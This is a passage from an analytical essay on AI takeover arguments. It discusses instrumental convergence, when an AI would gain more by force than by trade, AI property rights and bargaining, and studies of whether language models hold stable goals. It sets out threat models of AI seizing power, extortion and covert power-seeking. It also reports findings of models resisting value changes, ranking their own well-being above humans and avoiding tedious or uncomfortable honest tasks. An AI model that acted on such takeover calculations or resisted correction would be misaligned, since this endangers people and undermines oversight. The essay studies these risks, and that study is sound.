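A 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to the catastrophic claim. As Thorstad describes it, their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise its utility. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, even a town full of people, it will drain that region whenever the resources are worth more elsewhere. But sceptics dispute the premise that the agent would be indifferent, and the conclusion depends on it.

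### Options are not the same as control

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has random desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more actions, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that she tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her present desires, and actions that allow her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals.

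The bias towards later choices is closest to what Turner and colleagues proved. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and her desires are random, the first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow then offers Sia a game of Russian roulette. She can stop and stay alive, or play a round with a 1-in-6 chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices than stopping, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play. A bias towards having more choices can therefore lead an agent to risk its life.

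Having more options is also different from having control over people. Getting rid of people would remove a possible threat to Sia, but it might leave her with very few decisions to make, since other intelligent beings present her with decisions. Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

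The roulette example is as artificial as the theorems it is used against. Sia plays because her random desires may attach value to anything, including playing. A robot that wanted a tidy garden would gain nothing from another round, so it would take the safe option. The example is a good reason to distrust predictions based on random desires, but it gives little reason to think real AI systems would be careless about survival.

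*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that an AI system might understand the world so differently from people that it would have no interest in familiar kinds of power. The system might also discover kinds of power that people wouldn't recognise, so nobody would be watching for them.

### How a system picks its plans

Suppose an AI system is looking for a cure for a disease. A plan that relies on volunteers has an 80% chance of success, and a plan that takes over every hospital by force has a 95% chance. A system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will take over the hospitals, but a system that first rules out every plan involving force will ask for volunteers and accept the lower chance. Which plan a system picks therefore depends on how it decides, and not just on each plan's chance of success.

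Some people who worry about AI reply that nearly all plans for achieving something extremely difficult are dangerous, whoever carries them out. That may be true, and if no safe plan existed, the danger would come from the task itself. But where safe plans exist, the claim that most plans are dangerous predicts a system's behaviour only if the system picks plans in roughly the proportions in which someone has counted them. A system with a strong aversion to force would not pick plans in those proportions.

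A similar problem affects predictions about training. Turner now rejects arguments that count possible systems, and in his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he includes his own power-seeking papers among the irrelevant arguments. The memo's example is a neural network trained on 992 sums with four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible ones. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so judging by a simple count, we would expect the network to be unable to add. Trained networks nevertheless do well on sums that were not in their training data. Training favours some functions very strongly, and it might favour some goals just as strongly.

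A commenter on the memo objected that defenders of counting arguments had not meant to count functions in this way. It would be better to count how many settings of a network's internal numbers produce each kind of behaviour. Researchers don't understand the possible settings well enough to do this for an advanced AI system, so this count can't yet support either side.

### What ignorance can support

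Tarsney sets out the argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI dangerous as one about confidence. If most goals would give a system a reason to seek power, and developers can't reliably check which goals it has before releasing it, they shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. He doesn't claim that training draws goals at random, and he says future systems might predictably have values that make them avoid power or use it well. He doesn't defend the whole argument, and he thinks it unclear whether removing power-seeking tendencies will be hard. But he says even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

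Developers also can't rely on punishing attempts to seize power when they see them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this could teach a system to seek power discreetly, much as training an agent against a scanner could teach it to hide its ransomware.

This is a reasonable case for caution, but we can't treat a count as a forecast just because we are ignorant. An engineer who knows nothing about a bridge should not send a lorry across it, but she also has no basis for saying that it will collapse three times out of four. And developers do know something about their systems, because they choose the training data and can test the results, however imperfectly.

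Defenders are more convincing when they say that the takeover argument is about systems with near-absolute power, which could overpower everyone else. For such systems, the difficulty of ranking options by power mostly disappears. Tarsney's result about absolute power covers every expected utility maximiser, which seems to include benevolent ones.

Whether the argument that power is useful extends to seizing it by force depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a system that runs a port loses 1,000,000 points if it forces the neighbours out of their homes. One outcome it can be scored on is "the port does well and nobody was ever forced out". Once the system has used force, it can never reach that outcome, however much it controls afterwards. Force therefore can't give it absolute power over the outcomes it is scored on, though it might still accept control if people offered it. For a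 system scored only on the final number of containers, using force doesn't by itself rule out any outcome that affects the score.

The remaining prediction is conditional. A capable system that cares only about results, wants as much of something as possible and gives no weight to what people want will try to gain near-absolute power if doing so takes few enough resources. Tarsney's theorems make this hard to deny, but they don't show how likely developers are to build such a system, which depends on what training produces.

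## When would an AI system gain more by force than by trade?

Suppose an AI system has goals that people don't share and no objection to using force. It could try to seize everything, which would be worth 100 to it if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Or it could trade peacefully, which would be worth 70. If its chance of seizing everything is p, force is worth 100 × p on average, so force is the better plan only if p is above 0.7.

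This assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the system. If value grows with the square root of resources instead, victory is worth 10 and trade about 8.4, so p has to be above about 0.84. In general, force is the better plan when

p > (value of trade − value of failure) / (value of victory − value of failure).

Changing a single feature of the world or the goal can move this threshold a long way.

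| Change to the original example | Force is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | 0.84 |
| Value grows with the square of resources | 0.49 |
| Fighting destroys a fifth of what the system would win | 0.88 |
| A failed attempt still leaves the system with 40 | 0.50 |
| The system counts using force as a loss of 20, even if it wins | 0.90 |
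| Trade secures only 10 | 0.10 |
| People will shut the system down anyway, so peace is worth 0 | 0 |
| The system has no use for more than 50 | Never |

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik explains that whether an agent prefers to fight or compromise depends partly on how the value it gets grows with its share of resources. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning control of the future, so fighting is worth 50 out of 100 to each. But if the welfarists remove only the animals that the ecologists care about least, each side might get 60 for certain. An agent that wants one enormous happy brain, and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size, would get only a quarter of the maximum value from half of all matter. It would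 therefore prefer an even chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. A paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally falls between these two cases.

### Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover

Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI system would rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to plan, act on its plans, and stick to them long enough to finish. It must also consider takeover as an option. A person asked to fetch coffee doesn't normally think of conquering the world first, and would reject the idea if she did. Finally, the system must care about results far enough in the future for a takeover to help. A takeover that takes a month doesn't help a system that only cares about getting coffee in the next five minutes.

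Whether takeover is the system's best plan depends on five further factors, given here with their values from the example. They are how much the system values its best peaceful option (70), how much it values having taken over (100), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over (the loss of 20 in the table), how likely it is to succeed (p), and how bad it thinks a failed attempt would be (0).

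Carlsmith's main point is that classic arguments, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, assume that takeover would be very easy and possible by many routes. If takeover is almost certain to succeed, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and even the slightest preference for successful takeover over peace is enough to make a system attempt it. If there are many routes, a system that won't lie or kill can probably find one that doesn't count as lying or killing by its own definitions. These assumptions explain why the arguments seem to work for almost any goal.

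In an example from Bostrom, an AI system that wants to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. But if the system is already 99.9% sure, a takeover with a 1% chance of getting the paperclip destroyed would lower its chance of success to 99% at most, so it should leave the world alone. A takeover may also damage what the system wants to take. For example, someone who wants to rule a peaceful kingdom would end up ruling a wasteland if the only way to conquer it was with nuclear weapons.

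If an AI system had only a few ways to take over, crude training might be enough to block them. For example, if it could take over only by hacking data centres and lying to people, developers would need to give it a strong aversion to hacking and lying, but not perfect all its values. Carlsmith accepts that the situation would be extremely frightening if takeover were easy. But he thinks the incentives of weaker systems matter too, because those systems could help people prepare for stronger ones.

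### The case for lawful trade

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that AI systems with goals unlike ours would usually do better by trade than by force. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he imagines a paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities. If it steals or cheats, someone may catch it and switch it off, which would end its paperclip-making. If the law lets it own property, it can take a job and spend its wages on paperclips, and a more capable system could earn more.

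War also wastes resources, and anyone trying to conquer the world has to expect resistance from everyone else, including other AI systems. Barnett points out that almost nobody on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not taken his power by force. In terms of the example, he thinks trade is worth a lot, victory is worth less than it seems, and p is low.

A critic commenting on Barnett's essay attributes most of this peace to human psychology. Nearly everyone wants to fit in, so most people never spend months working out how to get away with fraud or murder. Because perhaps 99% of people care about the rules, most police officers and judges are honest enough to enforce them on the rest. If nearly everyone were a sociopath, nobody could rely on the police or judges.

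Barnett replies that people developed property rights and contract law by trial and error because these helped them work together, and that AI systems would adopt similar rules for the same reason. He thinks people mostly avoid cheating because they don't gain by it, and that cheating spreads when they do, as it did when students started using ChatGPT to write their essays. That example also supports his critic, because it suggests that good behaviour can disappear quickly when enforcement fails. Barnett's case therefore depends on laws that make AI systems likely to lose by using force.

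### Before and after AI systems can own property

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law does the opposite. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner doesn't profit from the time it spends on its own goals. The owner therefore has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner. If the system expects this, staying peaceful is worth nothing to it, as with the system in the table whose peaceful option is worth 0. Threatening it with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects to lose everything.

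Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI systems. An "attack" by people includes shutting a system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by AI systems is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

| What happens | Payoff under current law | Payoff if AI systems can own property and make contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
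| Only one attacks | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the other | 5,000 to the attacker, 0 to the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each from every trade, so over 5,000 each after 1,667 trades |

Under current law, each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact size.

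Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted would be an unreliable solution. People could still make a system work for them, but would have to treat it better. To prevent a war, this arrangement has to give the system more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and people more than the 3,000 they could expect from leaving the system alone. That is possible if there is 5,000 to share, but not if there is only 3,999. Treating the system better also leaves people with less, so it has reason to doubt that they will keep their promise to do so.

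A contract not to fight would be useless, because after a successful takeover there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small deals, though, such as a new vaccine in exchange for some computing time. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and a war would end them all. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them.

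This is a good argument for making peace more valuable to AI systems, but the model exaggerates how secure that peace would be, partly because it doesn't discount later trades. Discounting can limit the total value of trade. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally only mean that more trades were necessary, but more trades can't raise the total above that limit.

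Trust also matters, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Suppose both sides expect to make 2,000 trades, worth a total of 6,000 to each side. If an AI system thinks there is a 50% chance that people will attack it, staying peaceful and attacking are each worth 3,000 on average. If it thought an attack was slightly more likely, it would attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and think that giving AI systems legal rights would help to signal peaceful intentions.

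There is evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence suggests that trade can keep the peace between humans who have similar abilities and need each other. We can't assume it would do the same between humans and an AI system that could easily replace them.

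### Why take part of the profit?

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong accepts that an AI system could gain from trading with people even if it were better at everything. In his example, you need 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI system needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. You make a video and swap it for two hamburgers, which would have taken you 20,000 joules to make. The system uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers, instead of the 20 it would have needed to make a video.

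Both sides gain from the trade, but the system could gain far more by taking your energy. It could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules you spent making one. Economists explain this kind of trade by comparative advantage, meaning that each party does the work for which it gives up least. The theory explains why trading is better than not trading, but it doesn't compare trading with taking the other party's resources by force.

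Armstrong calculates that if you could make 100 videos in a day and the world ended that night, the system would try to rob you even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. This calculation leaves out what the system would lose by giving up the trade. Each swap saves it 10 joules, enough for half a video, so 100 swaps are worth 50 extra videos. Stealing your energy would let it make 50,000 videos. Robbery is therefore worth trying if its chance of success is above 1 in 1,000.

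Even this figure holds only if the system loses nothing but the trade when a robbery fails. Suppose it has as much energy as you do and would lose all of it in a failed robbery. Trading peacefully would give it 50,050 videos by the end of the day and a successful robbery 100,000, so robbery would be the better choice only if it had a better than even chance of success. The risk of losing its own property gives the system much more reason not to rob you than the gains from trade do. That supports letting AI systems own things, but their ownership protects people only while robbery has a serious chance of failing.

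Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful even to a system that was better at every job. In their example, a system has the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. People don't need chips to live, so the system might pay them to maintain its servers and keep its chips for finding primes. But if the scarce resource were energy, which people do need, the system would have a reason to take control of the power supply and let them starve.

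Comparative advantage explains why people might still find work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone would respect their property. A sufficiently powerful system could take their land and force them to maintain its servers. Paid work is better for the system than forced labour only if controlling people costs more than paying them.

### Bargaining with a side that keeps getting stronger

These arguments are partly about different kinds of system. Barnett's paperclip maximiser and the systems in Salib and Goldstein's model could do people serious harm but might lose a war. Armstrong's system is so efficient that it would gain enormously by taking other people's resources, and Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a superintelligence that people could not seriously resist. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would not restrain a system so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war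 and needed nothing that people had.

A system that gains more by trade now could gain more by force later. If its chance of success is 30% this year and 95% in ten years, its best plan in the original example is to trade now and attack later, much like Bostrom's pi calculator. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves. These rules would work only if people could enforce them.

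Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains how a change in strength could itself cause a war. Suppose people and AI systems are dividing resources worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any deal that gives each between 40 and 60.

The two sides could miss this deal by being overconfident. If the AI systems think they have a 70% chance of winning, they will demand at least 56. If people think their own chance is 60%, they will demand at least 48. These demands add up to 104, more than there is to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

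Even if people and AI systems agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal between them may not last. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. The AI systems have a 30% chance of winning today and will have a 90% chance in five years. People could expect 56 from fighting now. If they wait, the systems will accept nothing below 72, which leaves people with 28 at most. People therefore have a reason to attack early, and AI systems that realise this have a reason to attack even earlier. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow, and adds that sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth. The two sides would also find it hard to agree on an off switch, because a system that accepted one would immediately become weaker.

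As one side's advantage grows, a deal can avoid war and still leave the weaker side with very little. If the AI systems had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of what was at stake, they would accept nothing below about 98%, and people would get between about 1% and 2%. Even 2% of today's economy would not support eight billion people, though the same share of an economy a thousand times larger could make them rich.

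Barnett's critic argues that such a bargain can amount to extortion. An AI system could demand money for not releasing a deadly virus, then repeat the threat five minutes later for a much larger sum. As the systems grew stronger, their offers would get worse, until they offered only a painless death to people who didn't resist. Barnett replies that AI would create so much wealth that people could probably still retire comfortably, and would be better off than if it had never existed. He may be right about the wealth, but a deal that people accept only because they would lose a war is still coercion, even without fighting.

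### Whose property the law protects

Barnett gives another reason to think that strong AI systems would leave people's property alone. Today's best AI system will be obsolete once someone builds a better one, and if the strong can rob the weak, the better system could rob it. Today's best system should therefore want laws that protect everyone's property, just as young workers have a reason to support laws against robbing pensioners.

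Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AI systems could protect one another's property without protecting people's. The systems might be able to inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or build another AI that they all trust to represent them. People could not take part, because they would not know which designs to trust. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, revised in 2026, also suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't.

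Barnett's argument has a serious problem, because a law that protects all AI systems, however old, would meet an ageing system's need for security just as well as a law that also protects people. People and computer programs are also easy to tell apart. But it would be harder to exclude people if their property were mixed with AI systems' property. For example, suppose a pension fund owned half of a data centre and an AI system owned the rest. Seizing the pensioners' half could start a dispute over who controlled the building, and the system might lose more than it gained.

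### Many AI systems instead of one

Suppose ten equally strong AI systems own 9 units of resources each and people own the remaining 10. If one system tried to conquer everyone, it would have to fight the other nine as well as people. Even if it had a 5% chance of getting all 100 units, the attempt would be worth only 5 on average, so it would do better to keep its 9. In this case dispersed power protects people, even though no system cares about them.

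But the ten systems could also combine against people and take one unit each. If they were certain to win, each would end up with 10 units instead of 9. If they would lose everything by failing, they would need a better than 90% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. People's small share makes robbing them less tempting, but it gives them little protection against systems powerful enough to be almost sure of winning.

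Distrust between the systems could still deter an attack. After robbing people, nine of them might turn on the tenth. If joining the attack gives a system more than a 10% chance of losing everything to the others, it should refuse, even if victory over people is certain. Barnett's argument about obsolete systems depends on this risk. If the systems can inspect one another's minds and prove that they will stop after robbing people, they no longer have this reason to refuse.

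Like Drexler, Goldstein thinks AI systems would find it harder to unite if they differed from one another, and he would also give them ties to existing countries. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that can fail to overpower a man with six bullets because its members can't coordinate. Barnett expects each side in any future war of conquest to include both people and AI systems. Such a war could still kill a great many people, but it would not necessarily end with AI systems in control.

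Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that power will stay dispersed. They think one system might get so far ahead that it has no real rivals, or that several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. Carlsmith thinks people have a better chance of preventing one system from becoming that powerful than of preventing several with different values from taking over together. The number of AI systems is therefore not enough to show whether power is dispersed, because even ten different systems may act as a single agent if they can trust one another.

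### Losing influence without a fight

Peaceful trade can still leave people with little say over the future. Suppose people begin with 99% of all wealth and AI systems with 1%, and everyone obeys the law. People's wealth grows by 2% a year and the systems' by 10%, perhaps because the systems work all night and reinvest nearly everything they earn. After about 61 years the two groups have equal wealth. After about 122 years people are about eleven times as rich as at the start, but the AI systems own 99% of all wealth.

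Nobody has coerced anyone, and Barnett doesn't think this kind of outcome would be very bad. He compares it to one group of people becoming wealthier than another, and expects the AI systems to have minds as rich as ours. But if they turned out to feel nothing, keeping their contracts would not prevent the bleak future Carlsmith describes. People would also have given up most of their influence over what companies build and what scientists study.

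As with Carlsmith's law-abiding sect, whether the systems would impose their values would depend on how they used this wealth. They might spend it on their own projects and leave human communities alone, or they might buy the land around every town and lobby to change the property laws that had protected people.

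## Do current models pursue stable goals?

Arguments about war and trade assume that AI systems have stable goals. Barnett's paperclip maximiser will have the same goal in ten years as it has now, whether it is working, bargaining or fighting. Language models may not have such stable goals. A model can choose between two outcomes when asked, but its choice might change with the wording of the question, have no effect on how it does its work, or belong to a character that another prompt would replace.

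### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

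They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for answers that change from one occasion to the next. The model should then choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the bell curve's running total, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot 84% of the time. If no set of numbers predicts a model's answers well, no single ranking of outcomes lies behind them.

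Larger models fitted this description better. The largest had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random. The utilities that larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models questions without a list of options, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The rate at which models named the option with their highest fitted utility rose with scale, and exceeded 60% in the largest models. Forced choices therefore seem to measure something that also affects other answers. But naming a painting only answers a question about preferences, so this is weaker evidence that a model would act to get what it prefers.

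Some of the fitted values were alarming. Those for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' preferences were also less favourable to future changes in their values. This resembles the goal preservation on Bostrom's list, though Mazeika and colleagues say it does not mean that present models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by physical force, though some capable models were exceptions.

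### Small changes to the options

A utility function that fits one list of outcomes may not predict choices about other outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this by taking 100 outcomes from the earlier study and writing seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions of an outcome about a country's elections might range from completely rigged to completely fair. A model that prefers slightly rigged elections to some unrelated outcome should also prefer fair elections to it. If it doesn't, its preferences form the kind of cycle that money pumps exploit.

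The researchers had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and outcome, they checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences kept the right order throughout. When choosing directly between two versions from the same ladder, however, the models picked the better one 97% of the time.

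Model size made no clear difference, but letting a model reason before answering often helped. The table shows the share of curves in the right order for three sizes of the same OpenAI model.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model. GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

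A model would fail this test if it chose an outcome 10 times out of 20 and its improved version 9 times. Many of the failures seem to be small dips like this, since the curves mostly rise. But a model that ignored the improvements would pass, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58% of its curves had a clear trend, so at least a fifth of its curves must have passed without one. The results suggest that current models have rough preferences that usually favour improved outcomes, but lack the fine ordering that a utility function implies.

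Consistency also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models kept the right order in 68% of curves about human lives and other species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, and people disagree more about freedom than about whether to save lives. The lower consistency on freedom is unfortunate because whether a powerful system would leave people free depends heavily on how it weighs freedom against other things.

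Models' preferences can also change when the same choice is presented differently. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Most models offered close to half, and their dislike of inequality seemed stronger than people's. When the researchers disguised the game, for example as a currency exchange, the models became more selfish. In a longer game, where a job-seeker accepts or rejects successive offers, the models' choices were harder to explain by any fixed degree of patience.

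### When choices have consequences

A model that only answers "A" or "B" does not have to do the task it picks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. Some choices were between a short and a long version of the same job, such as converting temperatures or inventing metaphors. Others were between two questions from Quora or two pieces of professional work.

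The models had clear preferences. More capable models were especially likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious job. This is odd, because developers train models to be useful and people want to hand over tedious work. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. All else equal, a model would choose such a question over a comfortable one only about one time in seven.

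One result is good evidence that these tastes carry over between settings. The researchers gave each model free time to write about anything it liked, and 84% of the resulting essays were contemplative, often about memory, attention or silence. They wrote questions that called for similar essays and mixed them in with the real Quora questions. Almost every model preferred the new questions to every other kind.

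More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wang and colleagues found this even among models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the trend may come from weaker models' tendency to choose whichever option appears in a particular position. Excluding the models with the strongest position bias weakened the trend for Quora questions and largely removed it for professional work.

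This can be true even though Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from size. Wang and colleagues compared models of very different ability on a fixed set of tasks. Ajayi and colleagues changed the options, and a model can rank a fixed list consistently but still respond erratically when someone edits the items. They also mainly compared three models from one family, and the developers may have trained the smaller ones to copy the larger.

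A preference between tasks is also different from a goal about how the world should be. A model that would rather explain a concept than recommend a toaster has no obvious reason to acquire power, because its preference is about what it does next. The takeover argument applies only to a system that cares about outcomes beyond the task and will work to bring them about.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for this more directly. They fitted utilities for seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality or religion, or adopting a certain policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its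 entry won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcome.

The highly ranked outcomes made almost no difference to the quality of the models' writing, though they should have improved it if models worked for what they prefer. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, as the table shows.

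| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks highly, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

Judges rated the models' work higher when the models were urged to try hard, so the models had not already been doing their best, and the judges could recognise better work. The models did worse when the money would fund something harmful, so they probably weren't ignoring what it was for. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse work looks more like reluctance to help with harm than the pursuit of an outcome.

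Their result greatly weakens the inference from Mazeika and colleagues' utilities to goals. A model may rank lives by nationality when forced to choose, without trying harder to save the lives it ranks higher. But the experiment tested only one way a preference could affect behaviour. A conscientious translator would work equally well for any client and might still recommend one charity over another to a friend. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences did affect their donation advice and which requests they refused, with mixed or no effects on task performance. The models may also not have believed that a sponsor would pay.

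### Preferences that belong to a character

A language model with a fixed objective should keep that objective when asked to play someone else. According to the persona selection model, most of what users see comes from a character the language model has learned to play, so a different character could have different goals.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for these preferences inside two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted utilities to its choices. They then found a pattern in the network's internal activity that predicted each task's utility. In Gemma, they could move the chance that the model chose the first task in a pair from about 1% to about 99% by strengthening the pattern for that task and weakening it for the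 other. Random patterns of the same strength had no effect.

The pattern was stronger for harmless tasks when Gemma acted as the ordinary assistant, but stronger for harmful tasks when the researchers told it to play an evil character. Ratings from a separate program that read only the conversation text did not reverse. The pattern therefore seems to represent what the current character likes rather than a fixed feature of the task, such as its subject.

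The characters share some of this machinery. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a measure of only the assistant's preferences would have correlated negatively with the evil character's. But the pattern that the researchers had found using only the assistant had a weak positive correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences. They found similar results for every character they tested.

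If a single hidden agent played all of a model's characters, we might expect some preferences to stay the same across characters. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such preferences. They studied characters produced by prompting two models, so they can't rule out a hidden agent in a model with much more training on long tasks. Their results suggest, however, that a utility function fitted to the ordinary assistant describes only that assistant.

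This makes it harder to monitor models through their internal activity. Someone might use such a pattern to flag tasks that a model rates as bad, but under the evil character it would fail to flag the tasks it was meant to catch.

### Pursuing a goal that someone else has set

People mostly give AI agents their goals, so it also matters how persistently a model pursues a goal in its instructions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, moved through a maze one square at a time towards a goal. The model could see the whole maze, so the researchers could work out the best move at every step.

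In 7-by-7 mazes, 97% of the model's moves were among the best available. In 15-by-15 mazes, this fell to 79%. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was heading for the goal rather than following a habit such as preferring to move right.

The model could also complete an intermediate step towards its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two times in three. A model that optimised only for the goal in the prompt would have had no reason to favour that route. Arghal and colleagues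 suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

The researchers then trained a second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The maps were blurry, but they put the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the maze. Some of these moves must have fit the decoded map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one is often right.

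The model's activity also contained traces of planning. Before the model reasoned, the researchers could use this activity to predict its next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. After it reasoned, the next move became much easier to predict, but the longer plan became harder to predict. These traces may not drive the model's behaviour, because its moves did not change when the researchers altered activity in single layers at the places where they had read the map.

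A model can therefore be easy to distract even when it pursues an assigned goal flexibly, which is much of what Flint's definition of an optimising system requires. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would pursue the goal at other people's expense, because there was nobody else in the maze.

### Systematic errors and random ones

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while one with no stable goal should fail in different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure how AI systems fail.

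Suppose an AI system controls the heating in an office and should bring it to 20°C. Its average squared error over several mornings splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the target, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

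| Temperatures on four mornings | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 22, 24, 22, 24 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 19.9, 20.1, 19.9, 20.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

The first system behaves as if its goal were to keep the office at 23°C. The third either has no particular goal or is aiming for 20°C and repeatedly missing it.

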